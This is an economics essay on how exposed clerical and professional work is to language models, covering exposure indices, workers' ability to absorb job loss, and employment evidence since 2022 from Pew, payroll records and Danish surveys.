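In November 2026 they published a new index with updated rules. Their raters had to imagine a current system that can reason, plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own login, but has no custom connection to a company's internal databases. Several tasks that once needed extra software now need only the standard product. In the example, arranging meetings would move from E2 to E1 for the secretary, and so would researching earlier cases for the lawyer if the cases are on the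 public web. The secretary's score would rise from 0.6 to 0.7 and the lawyer's from 0.4 to 0.5.

The new index does not raise every score, though. Seven language models rated the tasks, and each split a task into steps and labeled it by the step that takes most of the time, so a task no longer counts as exposed just because a chatbot can do a minor part of it. After adjusting the ratings to match actual use of Claude, Mouchel and colleagues counted fewer exposed workers than under the 2023 labels when E2 tasks kept their half weight, but more when only direct exposure counted.

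They think no data can settle how much weight to give E2 tasks, and the choice makes a large difference for clerical work. Administrative support has an average exposure of 0.525 in Manning and Aguirre's figures, while Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that a model could in theory speed up 90 percent of office work. If both figures describe the same tasks, and the 90 percent counts E2 tasks in full, about 15 percent of clerical work was E1 and 75 percent was E2, because 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.525. This split is rough because the two studies weight tasks differently, but it suggests that clerical exposure in 2023 could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.90, depending on how much weight a forecaster gave to tasks that needed software that did not yet exist.

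By this reasoning, a system that can fill in forms and update a calendar without custom software should affect clerks more than most workers. The new index's results point somewhat the other way. Both the adjustment based on Claude's use and the extra information that Mouchel and colleagues gave their raters moved exposure toward legal, financial and analytical jobs and toward higher pay. The adjustment had the larger effect. Because it reflects who uses Claude, it could not capture clerical work that companies automate with other products.

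*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) cites a study in which experienced workers judged whether they would accept a language model's output on O*NET tasks. The success rate was about 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 60 percent across all models and dates in the study. More recent systems presumably do better.

### The objection that language models do not need rules

The main objection to using clerical history to forecast the effects of language models is that earlier office machines needed explicit rules. Language models draft, summarize and make judgments without them, so they can do much of the work of people who gained from those machines. The credit insurer Coface estimates that AI agents have the most potential in jobs made up largely of nonroutine mental work, with 29 percent of the work at risk in engineering and computing jobs and 24 percent in management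 and administration. If so, what happened to typists and tellers might be a poor guide to what will happen to engineers.

One argument is that language models extend automation to nonroutine work while still affecting routine work. Eloundou and colleagues compared their language-model exposure scores with older measures and found that occupations with more routine mental work scored higher. With pay and the other measures held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in routine mental work was associated with a score 0.066 higher in GPT-4's ratings and 0.036 higher in people's ratings. Clerks who were exposed to conventional software are usually exposed to language models as well.

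Explicit rules don't fully explain how computers displaced clerical work. Secretaries lost most of their typing because personal computers made it easy for managers to type, which didn't require programming a machine to do a secretary's job. Language models could repeat this on a larger scale. A lawyer who drafts letters and arranges meetings with a language model is using it as an aid, but the firm may then need fewer legal secretaries. Exposure scores count the gain under the lawyer's tasks and don't measure the effect on the secretary's job, so professionals' scores may partly forecast clerical losses.

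*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) similarly classes exposed clerical work as mainly open to automation and exposed professional work as mainly open to augmentation. Women are concentrated in the jobs open to automation. These classifications are judgments about tasks and do not predict how many clerical or professional jobs will disappear.

How job losses reach workers has depended mostly on how many people leave each year, whether demand is growing, and whom managers choose to retrain, rather than on the type of machine. With a single imaging system, Cabot Bank created better jobs on one floor and worse ones on another. There is no obvious reason these factors should matter less with language models.

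The objection still holds on two points. First, young women who could not become telephone operators found work in restaurants and typing, and many who might have become secretaries later trained for professions. Language models can do part of the work in many office occupations at once, so they leave fewer alternatives unaffected. Second, the history of clerical work offers little evidence about professionals, who mostly gained from computers. The closest precedent is from the 1970s, when computers reduced the number of managers as well as clerks, according to Osterman, though employment partly recovered within a few years.

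## Which exposed workers could absorb a job loss

Financial analysts and general office clerks have the same average exposure score, but they would probably lose different amounts if language models took over their work. The best evidence on what displaced workers lose comes from studies that follow the same people for years, although these studies cover earlier technologies and ordinary business closures.

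### Careers in shrinking occupations

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed a group of Swedes from 1985, when they were employed and aged 25 to 36, until 2013. They compared people whose occupations later declined with similar people whose occupations did not. They counted an occupation as declining if American employment in it had fallen by more than 25 percent since the mid-1980s. They used American figures partly because these were detailed enough to separate typists from secretaries.

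The declining occupations included typists and office telephone operators, but also welders and machine fitters. Workers in these occupations were more likely than others to be men and to work in manufacturing, so the averages do not describe clerks alone.

Over the 28 years, workers in declining occupations earned 5 percent less than people of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 pay, and 2 percent less than those who were also in similar occupations and industries. The loss equaled between one and a little over two years of starting pay. Edin and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits because workers in other occupations probably gained from new technology.

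Only 29 percent of people in the study were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013, and people whose occupation had declined were about 11 percentage points less likely to have stayed than similar people in other occupations. Edin and colleagues think that employers managed part of the decline through retirements and reduced hiring. The study follows only people who already had the jobs, so it leaves out anyone who missed out on a job because employers hired less.

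The third of workers who had earned least within their occupation did much worse, losing 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and more than a year of work. Edin and colleagues explain this using the example of typists who could become cashiers. If typists could change jobs without delay or expense, the best ones would lose most, because few of them would be equally outstanding cashiers. But finding a job takes time, and if more able workers find one sooner, the weakest typists lose most, which matches the Swedish records.

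Workers aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost slightly more employment than the younger group, about half of it because they retired earlier. The gap in yearly earnings also widened in the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s. Sweden spends heavily on helping people back into work, so losses elsewhere might be larger. But an earlier version of the study, with less precise estimates for the United States, found similarly modest average losses there.

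### New technology and experienced workers

Kogan and Papanikolaou studied the earnings of individual Americans between 1980 and 2010. With two colleagues, they matched the wording of patents to the tasks of occupations and separated technologies that took over routine work from those that mainly assisted nonroutine work. Papanikolaou (2025) summarizes the results in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*.

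Technologies that took over routine work lowered the earnings of existing workers with and without college degrees, in manual and mental occupations. These losses were not clearly related to age or to pay relative to colleagues. Older and better-paid workers did lose more than others from technologies that assisted nonroutine work.

Those technologies increased demand for the occupations they affected. New entrants earned more as a result, but many incumbents earned less, particularly older workers and people with high pay for their occupation. Papanikolaou suggests the high pay reflected specialized skills that were hard to use elsewhere. Job changes with a large fall in earnings accounted for more than half of the average loss.

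A growing occupation can therefore be risky for the people already in it. If language models led law firms to do more work and hire more lawyers, for example, an experienced lawyer could still lose out to a newcomer who used the models better. Edin and colleagues found that low earners lose most when an occupation shrinks. Clerical occupations are more likely to shrink than grow, while professional ones could do either.

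### Losses after a workplace closes

Workers lose more earnings when they lose a job suddenly. In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023), Athey, Simon and colleagues studied about 180,000 Swedish workers who lost their jobs when 21,000 workplaces closed between 1997 and 2014. They matched each one with three similar workers whose workplaces survived. The displaced workers earned 24 percent less than their matches after one year and 8 percent less after ten. These losses are larger than those of workers in declining occupations, many of whom never lost a job suddenly.

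They used a machine learning method called a causal forest to find out who lost most. It repeatedly divides workers by characteristics such as age, schooling or local unemployment, choosing the divisions that best separate large losses from small ones. It does this 2,000 times and averages the results. They predicted each worker's loss using only data from other closures, so the prediction could not simply reproduce what had happened at the worker's own workplace.

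A year after losing their jobs, the tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses earned 46 percent less, while the tenth with the smallest earned 5.9 percent less. Over seven years, the first group lost nearly two years' pay and the second about four months' pay. The worst-affected workers lost earnings mainly because they were out of work, while lower pay in a new job mattered more for those in the middle.

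Older workers lost more than younger ones at every level of schooling, and less educated workers lost more at every age. People in routine jobs, in manufacturing and in thinly populated areas also did worse. The best rule Athey and colleagues found for directing help using only two characteristics gave priority to older workers in routine occupations. Many clerks fit that description, but the study doesn't report separate results for them, and losses were smaller in cities and in publicly funded industries, where many clerks work.

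### Do graduates lose more or less?

Other research, however, has found larger losses among more educated workers. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2018 American study by the economist Braga in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for high school dropouts. Braga's explanation is that employers had invested more in training the graduates, and much of that training was useful only at the old firm.

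Both findings can be true because wages and earnings measure different things. Athey and colleagues counted everyone's earnings, including the zero earnings of people who found no work. Wage studies usually cover only those who found a new job. Suppose 100 dropouts and 100 graduates lose their jobs. If 70 of the dropouts find work at 3 percent less pay, the group's total earnings fall by 32 percent. If 90 of the graduates find work at 20 percent less, their total earnings fall by 28 percent, a smaller loss despite the larger pay cut.

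The studies also cover different countries, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between those countries. Still, Athey and colleagues' results suggest that a clerk without a degree is more likely to have trouble finding any job, and a graduate more likely to find one that pays less.

A graduate who takes a large pay cut can still earn more than a clerk who never lost a job. The median American accountant earned $83,680 in 2025. After a 20 percent cut, that accountant would earn about $66,900, compared with $50,670 for the median bookkeeping clerk. But the accountant may have a mortgage and student loans based on the higher salary, and the percentage cut does not show how hard it would be to live on less.

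### The adaptive capacity index

Manning and Aguirre combined this kind of evidence in an index that ranks 356 American occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. It has four components:

- Savings: the wealth of the typical worker in the occupation, excluding any home, business or vehicle and subtracting unsecured debts.
- Transferable skills: how similar the occupation's skills and activities are to those of other occupations.
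- Local job market: the number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work.
- Age: the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score.

The evidence that savings help displaced workers is mixed. In research that Manning and Aguirre review, severance payments worth two months' earnings let people search longer but did not noticeably raise their pay in the next job. Savings did protect households' spending during unemployment. The evidence for transferable skills is more direct. Workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable lost 1 to 4 percent less in earnings.

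To measure transferability, Manning and Aguirre used the government's O*NET ratings of how important each skill and activity is in each occupation. They scored every pair of occupations for similarity, then averaged an occupation's scores, giving more weight to occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to have more jobs in 2034:

transferability = sum of (similarity × jobs expected in 2034) / sum of (jobs expected in 2034)

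For example, suppose a clerk could move to two occupations. One has a similarity of 0.9 and an expected 1 million jobs, and the other has a similarity of 0.5 and an expected 3 million jobs. The clerk's transferability is (0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) / 4 = 0.6.

The four components are in different units, so Manning and Aguirre converted each to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, after limiting extreme values. They reversed the sign for age, averaged the four scores with equal weight, and turned the average into a percentile. An occupation at the 75th percentile has a higher average score than the occupations that employ 75 percent of workers.

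### Office clerks and financial analysts

Adaptive capacity tends to rise with exposure to language models, with a correlation of 0.50. The most exposed quarter of occupations employs 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with adaptive capacity above the median, while 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of all workers covered, work in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity.

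| Occupation | Exposure, out of 100 | Adaptive capacity, percentile | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 58 | 11 | 170,000 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Legal secretaries | 75 | 37 | 155,000 |
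| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56 | 99 | 646,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |

General office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million exposed workers with low adaptive capacity. Women hold 86 percent of the jobs in this group, or about 5.2 million, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings report on the research by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026). Legal secretaries are the most exposed clerks in the table, but their adaptive capacity is too high for them to be in this group.

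The professionals also differ from one another more than the table shows. Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisers rank only moderately among highly exposed occupations in their ability to absorb a job loss, despite their savings, because their skills are specialized or many of them are older.

The vulnerable jobs are spread fairly evenly across the country, making up 3.1 to 5.2 percent of employment in nine out of ten urban areas. The highest shares are in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, where government offices and universities employ many clerks.

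### Why some sources say 3.3 million

The current estimate of highly exposed workers with low adaptive capacity is 6.1 million, which appears in the paper's full text dated January 9, 2026, and in the Brookings report published later that month. The National Bureau of Economic Research's web page for the book that includes the paper gives 3.3 million, or 2.5 percent of the workers covered. That figure comes from a version that covered 300 occupations and 91.9 percent of the workforce, while the current version covers 356 occupations and 95.9 percent.

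The extra occupations probably explain only part of the difference, because they employ about 4 percent of the workforce and many of their workers would not be vulnerable. The cutoff probably matters more. General office clerks are at the 22nd percentile, just inside the bottom quarter, so a small change in the data could add or remove 2.5 million people. With the January figures, a cutoff at the 20th percentile would give 2.3 million vulnerable workers, and one just above the 30th, 7.4 million. The finding that most of these workers are clerks is much more stable than the total.

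### Equal weights and the role of savings

Manning and Aguirre gave the four components equal weight for simplicity and transparency, but Papanikolaou argues that the weights should reflect how much each component reduces the cost of losing a job. When Manning and Aguirre tried other weights and measures, exposure and adaptive capacity still rose together, and most of the vulnerable workers were still clerks.

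However, the index's correlation with exposure depends heavily on savings. Exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with the density of the local job market, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Exposed occupations also have slightly more workers over 55, which lowers their scores. The correlations that Manning and Aguirre publish imply that an index without savings would correlate at about 0.3 with exposure, and one based only on skills and age at less than 0.1.

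On this evidence, exposed professionals are better able to absorb a job loss mainly because they have more savings and tend to live in big cities. Their skills are only a little easier to use in other jobs. Savings would help a displaced analyst pay the bills during a long search, but the analyst might still have to accept a much worse job.

Papanikolaou also questions leaving out the value of people's homes, which are many households' main form of saving. A secretary who has paid off her mortgage may count as having almost no savings. Manning and Aguirre left homes out because owners cannot quickly turn them into cash, and owning a house can also make it harder to move for work.

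### Individuals, young workers and entrants

An occupation's average can be a poor guide to any one person in it. Among people who lost their jobs in the same Swedish closure, Athey and colleagues found that the most vulnerable tenth lost 40 percent of their earnings in the first year, while the least vulnerable tenth lost 12 percent. Edin and colleagues also found that outcomes differed greatly by pay within an occupation. The Brookings report gives the example of two computer network architects with the same score, a 30-year-old in San Francisco with varied experience and a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company. A young secretary with a degree in a large city might likewise cope better than some analysts.

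The age component treats being young as an advantage, but young workers can also lose a lot. In one study that Manning and Aguirre review, young American men who lost their jobs earned 18.3 percent less at first and 9.1 percent less after five years. Another found that job loss cost the youngest and oldest workers more than those in between. Even a small setback early in a career can greatly reduce total earnings, because it can slow pay growth for decades. Manning and Aguirre did test a version that included the share of workers under 25.

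The index also covers only people who already have jobs. Financial analysts rank at 99, but that rank doesn't apply to a graduate who wants to become an analyst and finds that banks have stopped hiring beginners. The graduate has no severance pay, little savings and no experience to offer another employer. If companies adjust to language models by hiring fewer people, as they often did with earlier office machines, much of the harm could fall on people the index leaves out.

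### Losing a job when similar jobs are disappearing

Most evidence on displacement comes from times when one employer or occupation shrank while others kept hiring. According to the Brookings report, the index is least informative when AI affects many related occupations at once, because the number of available jobs may then matter more than a worker's savings or skills.

The transferability score is a particular problem because a secretary's skills are most like those of other office workers, and the score counts jobs in those occupations in her favor even if language models can do much of the same work. It allows for this only through the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts, which have been too optimistic about bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks. If many displaced clerks moved into the same alternative, such as child care, they could also push down pay there.

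Professionals' scores could be too high for the same reason. Edin and colleagues point out that the declines they studied were gradual and mostly spared the most skilled occupations. They warn that professionals who have invested heavily in specialized skills might lose more than the workers in their study if new technology reduced demand for those skills.

Retraining has recently helped some exposed workers. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) found in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* that training raised the earnings of people from highly exposed occupations by about $900 a quarter before 2020 and $2,900 a quarter in 2022 to 2024. Most of the improvement came from moving into less exposed work. Unemployment was low for most of the later period, so trainees had plenty of openings. The gains could be smaller if many more people tried to make the same move.

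## Employment in exposed jobs since 2022

Manning and Aguirre's index describes who would struggle after losing a job, while employment data show how workers in exposed occupations have fared so far. Total employment in these occupations has kept growing since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Within some of them, women without degrees and people in their early twenties have done worse than others, but there is little sign yet of losses among experienced professionals.

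### Women without four-year degrees

In October 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organization, used the government's monthly household survey to compare employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026 (Smith 2026, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*).

Pew scored 480 occupations from zero to 3.5 for how much generative AI could do, or help with, their important tasks. *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), a news report on the study, lists scores of 0.70 for construction laborers, 1.64 for bank tellers, 3.09 for accountants and 3.20 for financial managers. The least exposed occupation scores zero, but its workers may still have some tasks that AI could help with. The score does not measure whether employers use AI.

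Pew then estimated how employment growth changed with each extra point of exposure. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, sets out the results by education:

| Difference in employment growth per extra point of exposure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, including associate degrees | +3.6% | −6.0% |
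| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

These figures compare occupations with one another, so they do not mean that 9.5 percent of less educated women lost their jobs. If the number of women with a high school education stays at 1,000 in an occupation that scores 1, the estimate implies about 905 in an occupation that also started with 1,000 but scores 2, and 819 in one that scores 3. For men, the numbers would be 1,088 and 1,184. The effect also compounds in Pew's overall figures for men, whose employment fell by 4.9 percent at a score of zero and rose by 17.8 percent at 3.5. That gap matches a compounded difference of 6.3 percent per point (0.951 × 1.063^3.5 ≈ 1.178).

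The men's gains involve few people, because most men without degrees work in less exposed jobs such as truck driving and construction. In an occupation with 910 women and 90 men without degrees, one extra point of exposure means about 86 fewer women and 8 more men.

Pew's study finds employment losses among women without degrees, many of whom work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. It compares the number of people in each occupation in two periods, so it cannot show whether employers dismissed workers, did not replace those who retired or hired fewer new ones.

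Pew also says that the pattern does not prove AI caused the change. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and much else happened between 2019 and 2023. An occupation can also lose women without degrees and stay the same size, if employers hire graduates instead. Dillender and Forsythe found that graduates' share of office jobs was rising well before ChatGPT. Women's overall employment growth hardly varied with exposure, which fits this explanation.

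### Clerical vacancies and pay

The most direct evidence on clerical hiring comes from Australia. Switzer's *Three charts that show how female-dominated jobs are actually the most exposed* (2026) uses government data on online job vacancies. Between June 2025 and June 2026, vacancies fell about 22 percent for both personal assistants and bookkeepers, and about 9 percent for general clerks. Vacancies for all jobs fell 1.7 percent, while those for electricians rose 14.3 percent.

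A 22 percent fall in vacancies can mean a much smaller fall in jobs. If a country has 1,000 bookkeepers and 150 leave each year, employers who replace them all advertise 150 jobs. If employers advertise 22 percent fewer, or 117, the occupation shrinks by 33 people, about 3 percent, without any dismissals. Vacancies also fall when fewer people quit, even if the number of jobs stays the same.

American evidence on clerical jobs is patchier. The latest official total, 16.5 million office and administrative support jobs in 2025, does not by itself show whether the decline sped up after 2022. *Women at the sharp end as AI takes over administrative roles*, a Financial Times article republished in the Irish Times, reports that advertisements for administrative assistants on the job site Indeed were 5.4 percent below their pre-pandemic level. That is a small fall for an occupation that had been shrinking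 for years.

The same article describes people who had lost clerical jobs. Jennifer Maffei, a recruiter who places administrative staff, said that a growing number of these workers were coming to her from big companies that expected AI to do part of their work. Kelly Norton, an executive assistant in Las Vegas who had earned a six-figure salary a few years earlier, was applying for ten jobs a day, most paying about half as much. Some of Maffei's clients had moved into project management or human resources, and some former legal assistants had returned to law firms as paralegals.

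These workers lost jobs or rank they already held, and a count of vacancies misses such losses. But a recruiter mostly meets people who are looking for work, so her experience cannot show how common these losses are. Norton also used AI skillfully and had built tools with it for her bosses, but this did not protect her from a weak market.

Workers in exposed jobs may also lose pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that growth in inflation-adjusted pay was 6.7 percent lower after 2023 in occupations where people used Claude heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. Pay growth was 10.7 percent lower for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect for top earners. Other studies have found much smaller effects on pay, or none, so this result needs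 confirmation.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Better data exist on age. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

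Overall employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. To compare them, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how far the exposed jobs had fallen behind:

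0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19 percent below what it would have been if it had kept pace. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. The reduced hiring resembles the attrition in the offices Weinberg studied in the 1950s. It also explains why Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

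Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them. A one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use was associated with roughly 10 percent lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, and the difference shrank with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models can replace knowledge found in textbooks and manuals more easily than knowledge gained from practice.

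The losses extend beyond graduates' jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study every month, shows employment falling noticeably among customer service representatives up to age 30 and growing among older ones. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, which include most clerical jobs, the gap between more and less exposed work also extends up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

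The dashboard's October 2026 update also reports women's and men's employment separately. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, women's employment fell by 4.5 percent a year after ChatGPT's release and men's by 2.5 percent. In the least exposed occupations, women's grew by 1.3 percent a year and men's by 2.7 percent. The gap between the sexes was 2 points a year in the most exposed jobs and 1.4 points in the least exposed, a much smaller difference than Pew's results suggest. Pew covered all ages and started from 2017–19, so part of its gap may have opened before ChatGPT.

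About 44 percent of young women were in the most exposed group of jobs, compared with 32 percent of young men. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, reports the researchers' view that AI is not the main reason for young women's slower employment growth. That is reasonable if the question is whether AI affects men and women in the same job differently. But if language models reduce hiring in exposed occupations, women will lose more openings because more of them would have worked there, as happened when typing jobs disappeared.

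### How well the payroll findings hold up

ADP's customers tend to be larger firms, and their employees are more concentrated in exposed occupations than American workers generally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. From 2022 to 2024, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 2 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The gap in ADP's payroll records was 13 points.

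The payroll records and the survey agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. In education, health and public administration, the payroll records show a 7-point gap, but in the survey the most exposed jobs grew 25 points faster. This disagreement matters for clerical work because universities, hospitals and government offices employ many clerks. The Census Bureau's recent changes to its population estimates account for part of the disagreement.

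Studies of new graduates also differ. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among graduates with the most exposed degrees initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. A broader rate, which included graduates who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed, was nearly 2 points higher but had not risen significantly either.

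These findings are compatible. An accounting graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but is still employed, so the loss would appear in the first study but not in the second. Fairlie and Wu's main results also average across all recent graduates, which could hide a loss among those with the most exposed degrees.

### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Studies of exposed occupations cannot show whether the employers that reduced hiring were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this in Denmark by linking a survey of workers to official records of their pay, hours and occupations. The late-2024 survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, customer support staff, accountants and software developers, and received replies from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

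One study compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, chatbot use had not changed average pay or hours by more than 2 percent in either direction. The same was true for total hours at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots. The study found no significant effect on pay in any of the 11 occupations, although the estimates for single occupations were imprecise.

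Denmark had also lost young workers in several exposed occupations, including customer support and software development. But employers that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers' share of employment any more than others had. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated the largest effect consistent with their estimates:

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

Young workers' share of employment had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 0.33 points at the 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots. That limit equals about 0.14 points across all workplaces, so encouraging chatbots could explain at most about a quarter of the fall.

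This is the strongest evidence that something other than chatbots caused much of the early decline in young workers' jobs, but it has limits. About 40 percent of workers in workplaces that did not promote chatbots had used them anyway, so the comparison group included many users. An employer could also have stopped hiring because it expected AI to improve, without encouraging anyone to use it. The records also stop in December 2024, and the gap in the American payroll data has continued to widen since then.

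The survey found that about 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support and, to some extent, office clerical work. Pay for those who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points more than for other Danish workers. Chatbots may have helped some newcomers into clerical jobs, or people who were already changing jobs may have found chatbots more useful.

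### Experienced professionals

Few of the studies find losses among experienced professionals. Pew found no significant relationship between exposure and employment for graduates, and the payroll records show employment growing among older workers in exposed occupations. In Denmark, the hours of people who had been at a workplace before chatbots arrived did not change when their employer adopted the technology.

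Workers in exposed jobs could still have lost pay that ADP's figures don't include, because the figures cover base salaries but not bonuses or shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed jobs. Base pay grew slightly more slowly in more exposed occupations among people who stayed with the same employer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a California study of unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

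The table shows what each study found for the three groups. A dash means that its results do not separate that group.

| Study | Clerical women without degrees | Young entrants | Experienced professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (Pew) | Fewer jobs as exposure rises | – | No significant change for graduates |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | – | 19% gap, mainly from less hiring | No comparable gap |
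| *Graduating into Disruption* | – | Lower employment and earnings | – |
| Fairlie and Wu | – | No rise in graduates' unemployment | – |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | No effect on office clerks' pay | Fewer jobs, but not because of adopting workplaces | No effect on pay or hours |
| Edlich and Slok | Slower pay growth for low earners of both sexes | – | No effect on top earners' pay |

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

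Some large employers have cut clerical jobs while investing in AI. The shipping group Maersk announced it would cut 1,000 administrative jobs worldwide, and wider layoffs at companies such as Procter & Gamble and Amazon have also included corporate support staff, according to The Irish Times. In the payroll records, employment has fallen substantially among young software developers and customer service representatives, though only the customer service representatives are clerical workers.

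Counts of layoffs attributed to AI are unreliable because they depend on what companies choose to say. Brookings points out in a review of the research on AI and jobs that investors and others press executives to show that they are using AI. Blaming AI for layoffs also sounds better than admitting to hiring too many people after the pandemic. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because it would upset staff or customers. Layoff counts also miss jobs that employers leave unfilled, and young workers seem to have lost out mainly through this lack of hiring.

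SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), a blog post, describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. The same share of all American workers would be about 5 million people. But that estimate is based on fewer than 40 respondents, and a dismissed worker may not know why the employer cut the job. About 9 percent of those surveyed said they had received a promotion or advancement related to AI.

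### Other explanations

Many economists think that something other than AI explains most of the recent falls in employment. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, while others blamed excessive hiring by technology companies, remote work and distortions from the pandemic. These explanations mostly concern young workers. For women in clerical jobs, the main alternative explanation is that their jobs were already disappearing.

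Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brookings describes research showing that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall that year, which fits the rise in interest rates better than the release of ChatGPT. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction, where exposure to AI is low. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations stayed at 18 points. Their measure uses interest rate changes from before 2020 and works best for industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs. The gap also kept growing after rates began to fall, which is harder to explain by higher interest rates.

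Employers hired heavily in exposed occupations during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. It is now about 17 points below its level before the pandemic, so a return to normal cannot explain the whole decline. The pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations or technology firms.

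Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, and it could make jobs easier to move abroad. Accounting for remote work reduced the 18-point gap only to about 15 to 17 points, depending on the measure. Young workers' employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, which are also hard to move abroad. This suggests that offshoring is not the whole explanation, but none of these studies measured it directly. However, researchers who used online professional profiles found that remote work explained much more of the gap, and Fairlie and Wu found some link between remote work and graduates' unemployment in 2026.

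Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the largest difference, cutting the gap from 18 points to 9. Employers' demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or the pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared. Alternatively, language models may be best at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data cannot separate these explanations, so it is uncertain how much of the gap reflects AI, even before allowing for the differences between payroll and survey data.

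A general slowdown in hiring also hurts people looking for a first job more than those who already have one. Lichtenberg cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis that attributes most of the worsening in young workers' prospects since 2023 to a fall in job openings across the economy. The fall in openings can explain why young workers as a group did badly, but it explains less well why exposed jobs did worse than others.

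For women without degrees, the long decline of clerical work is the strongest rival explanation. Deming, Ong and Summers found that the office support share of employment fell by 22 percent in the decade to 2022, or about 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, it would have fallen by another 14 percent between mid-2018 and autumn 2024, the midpoints of Pew's two periods. For women with a high school education, Pew's estimate implies a drop of about the same size in one occupation relative to another that is 1.5 points less exposed. The older trend, rather than language models, could therefore account for much of what Pew found.

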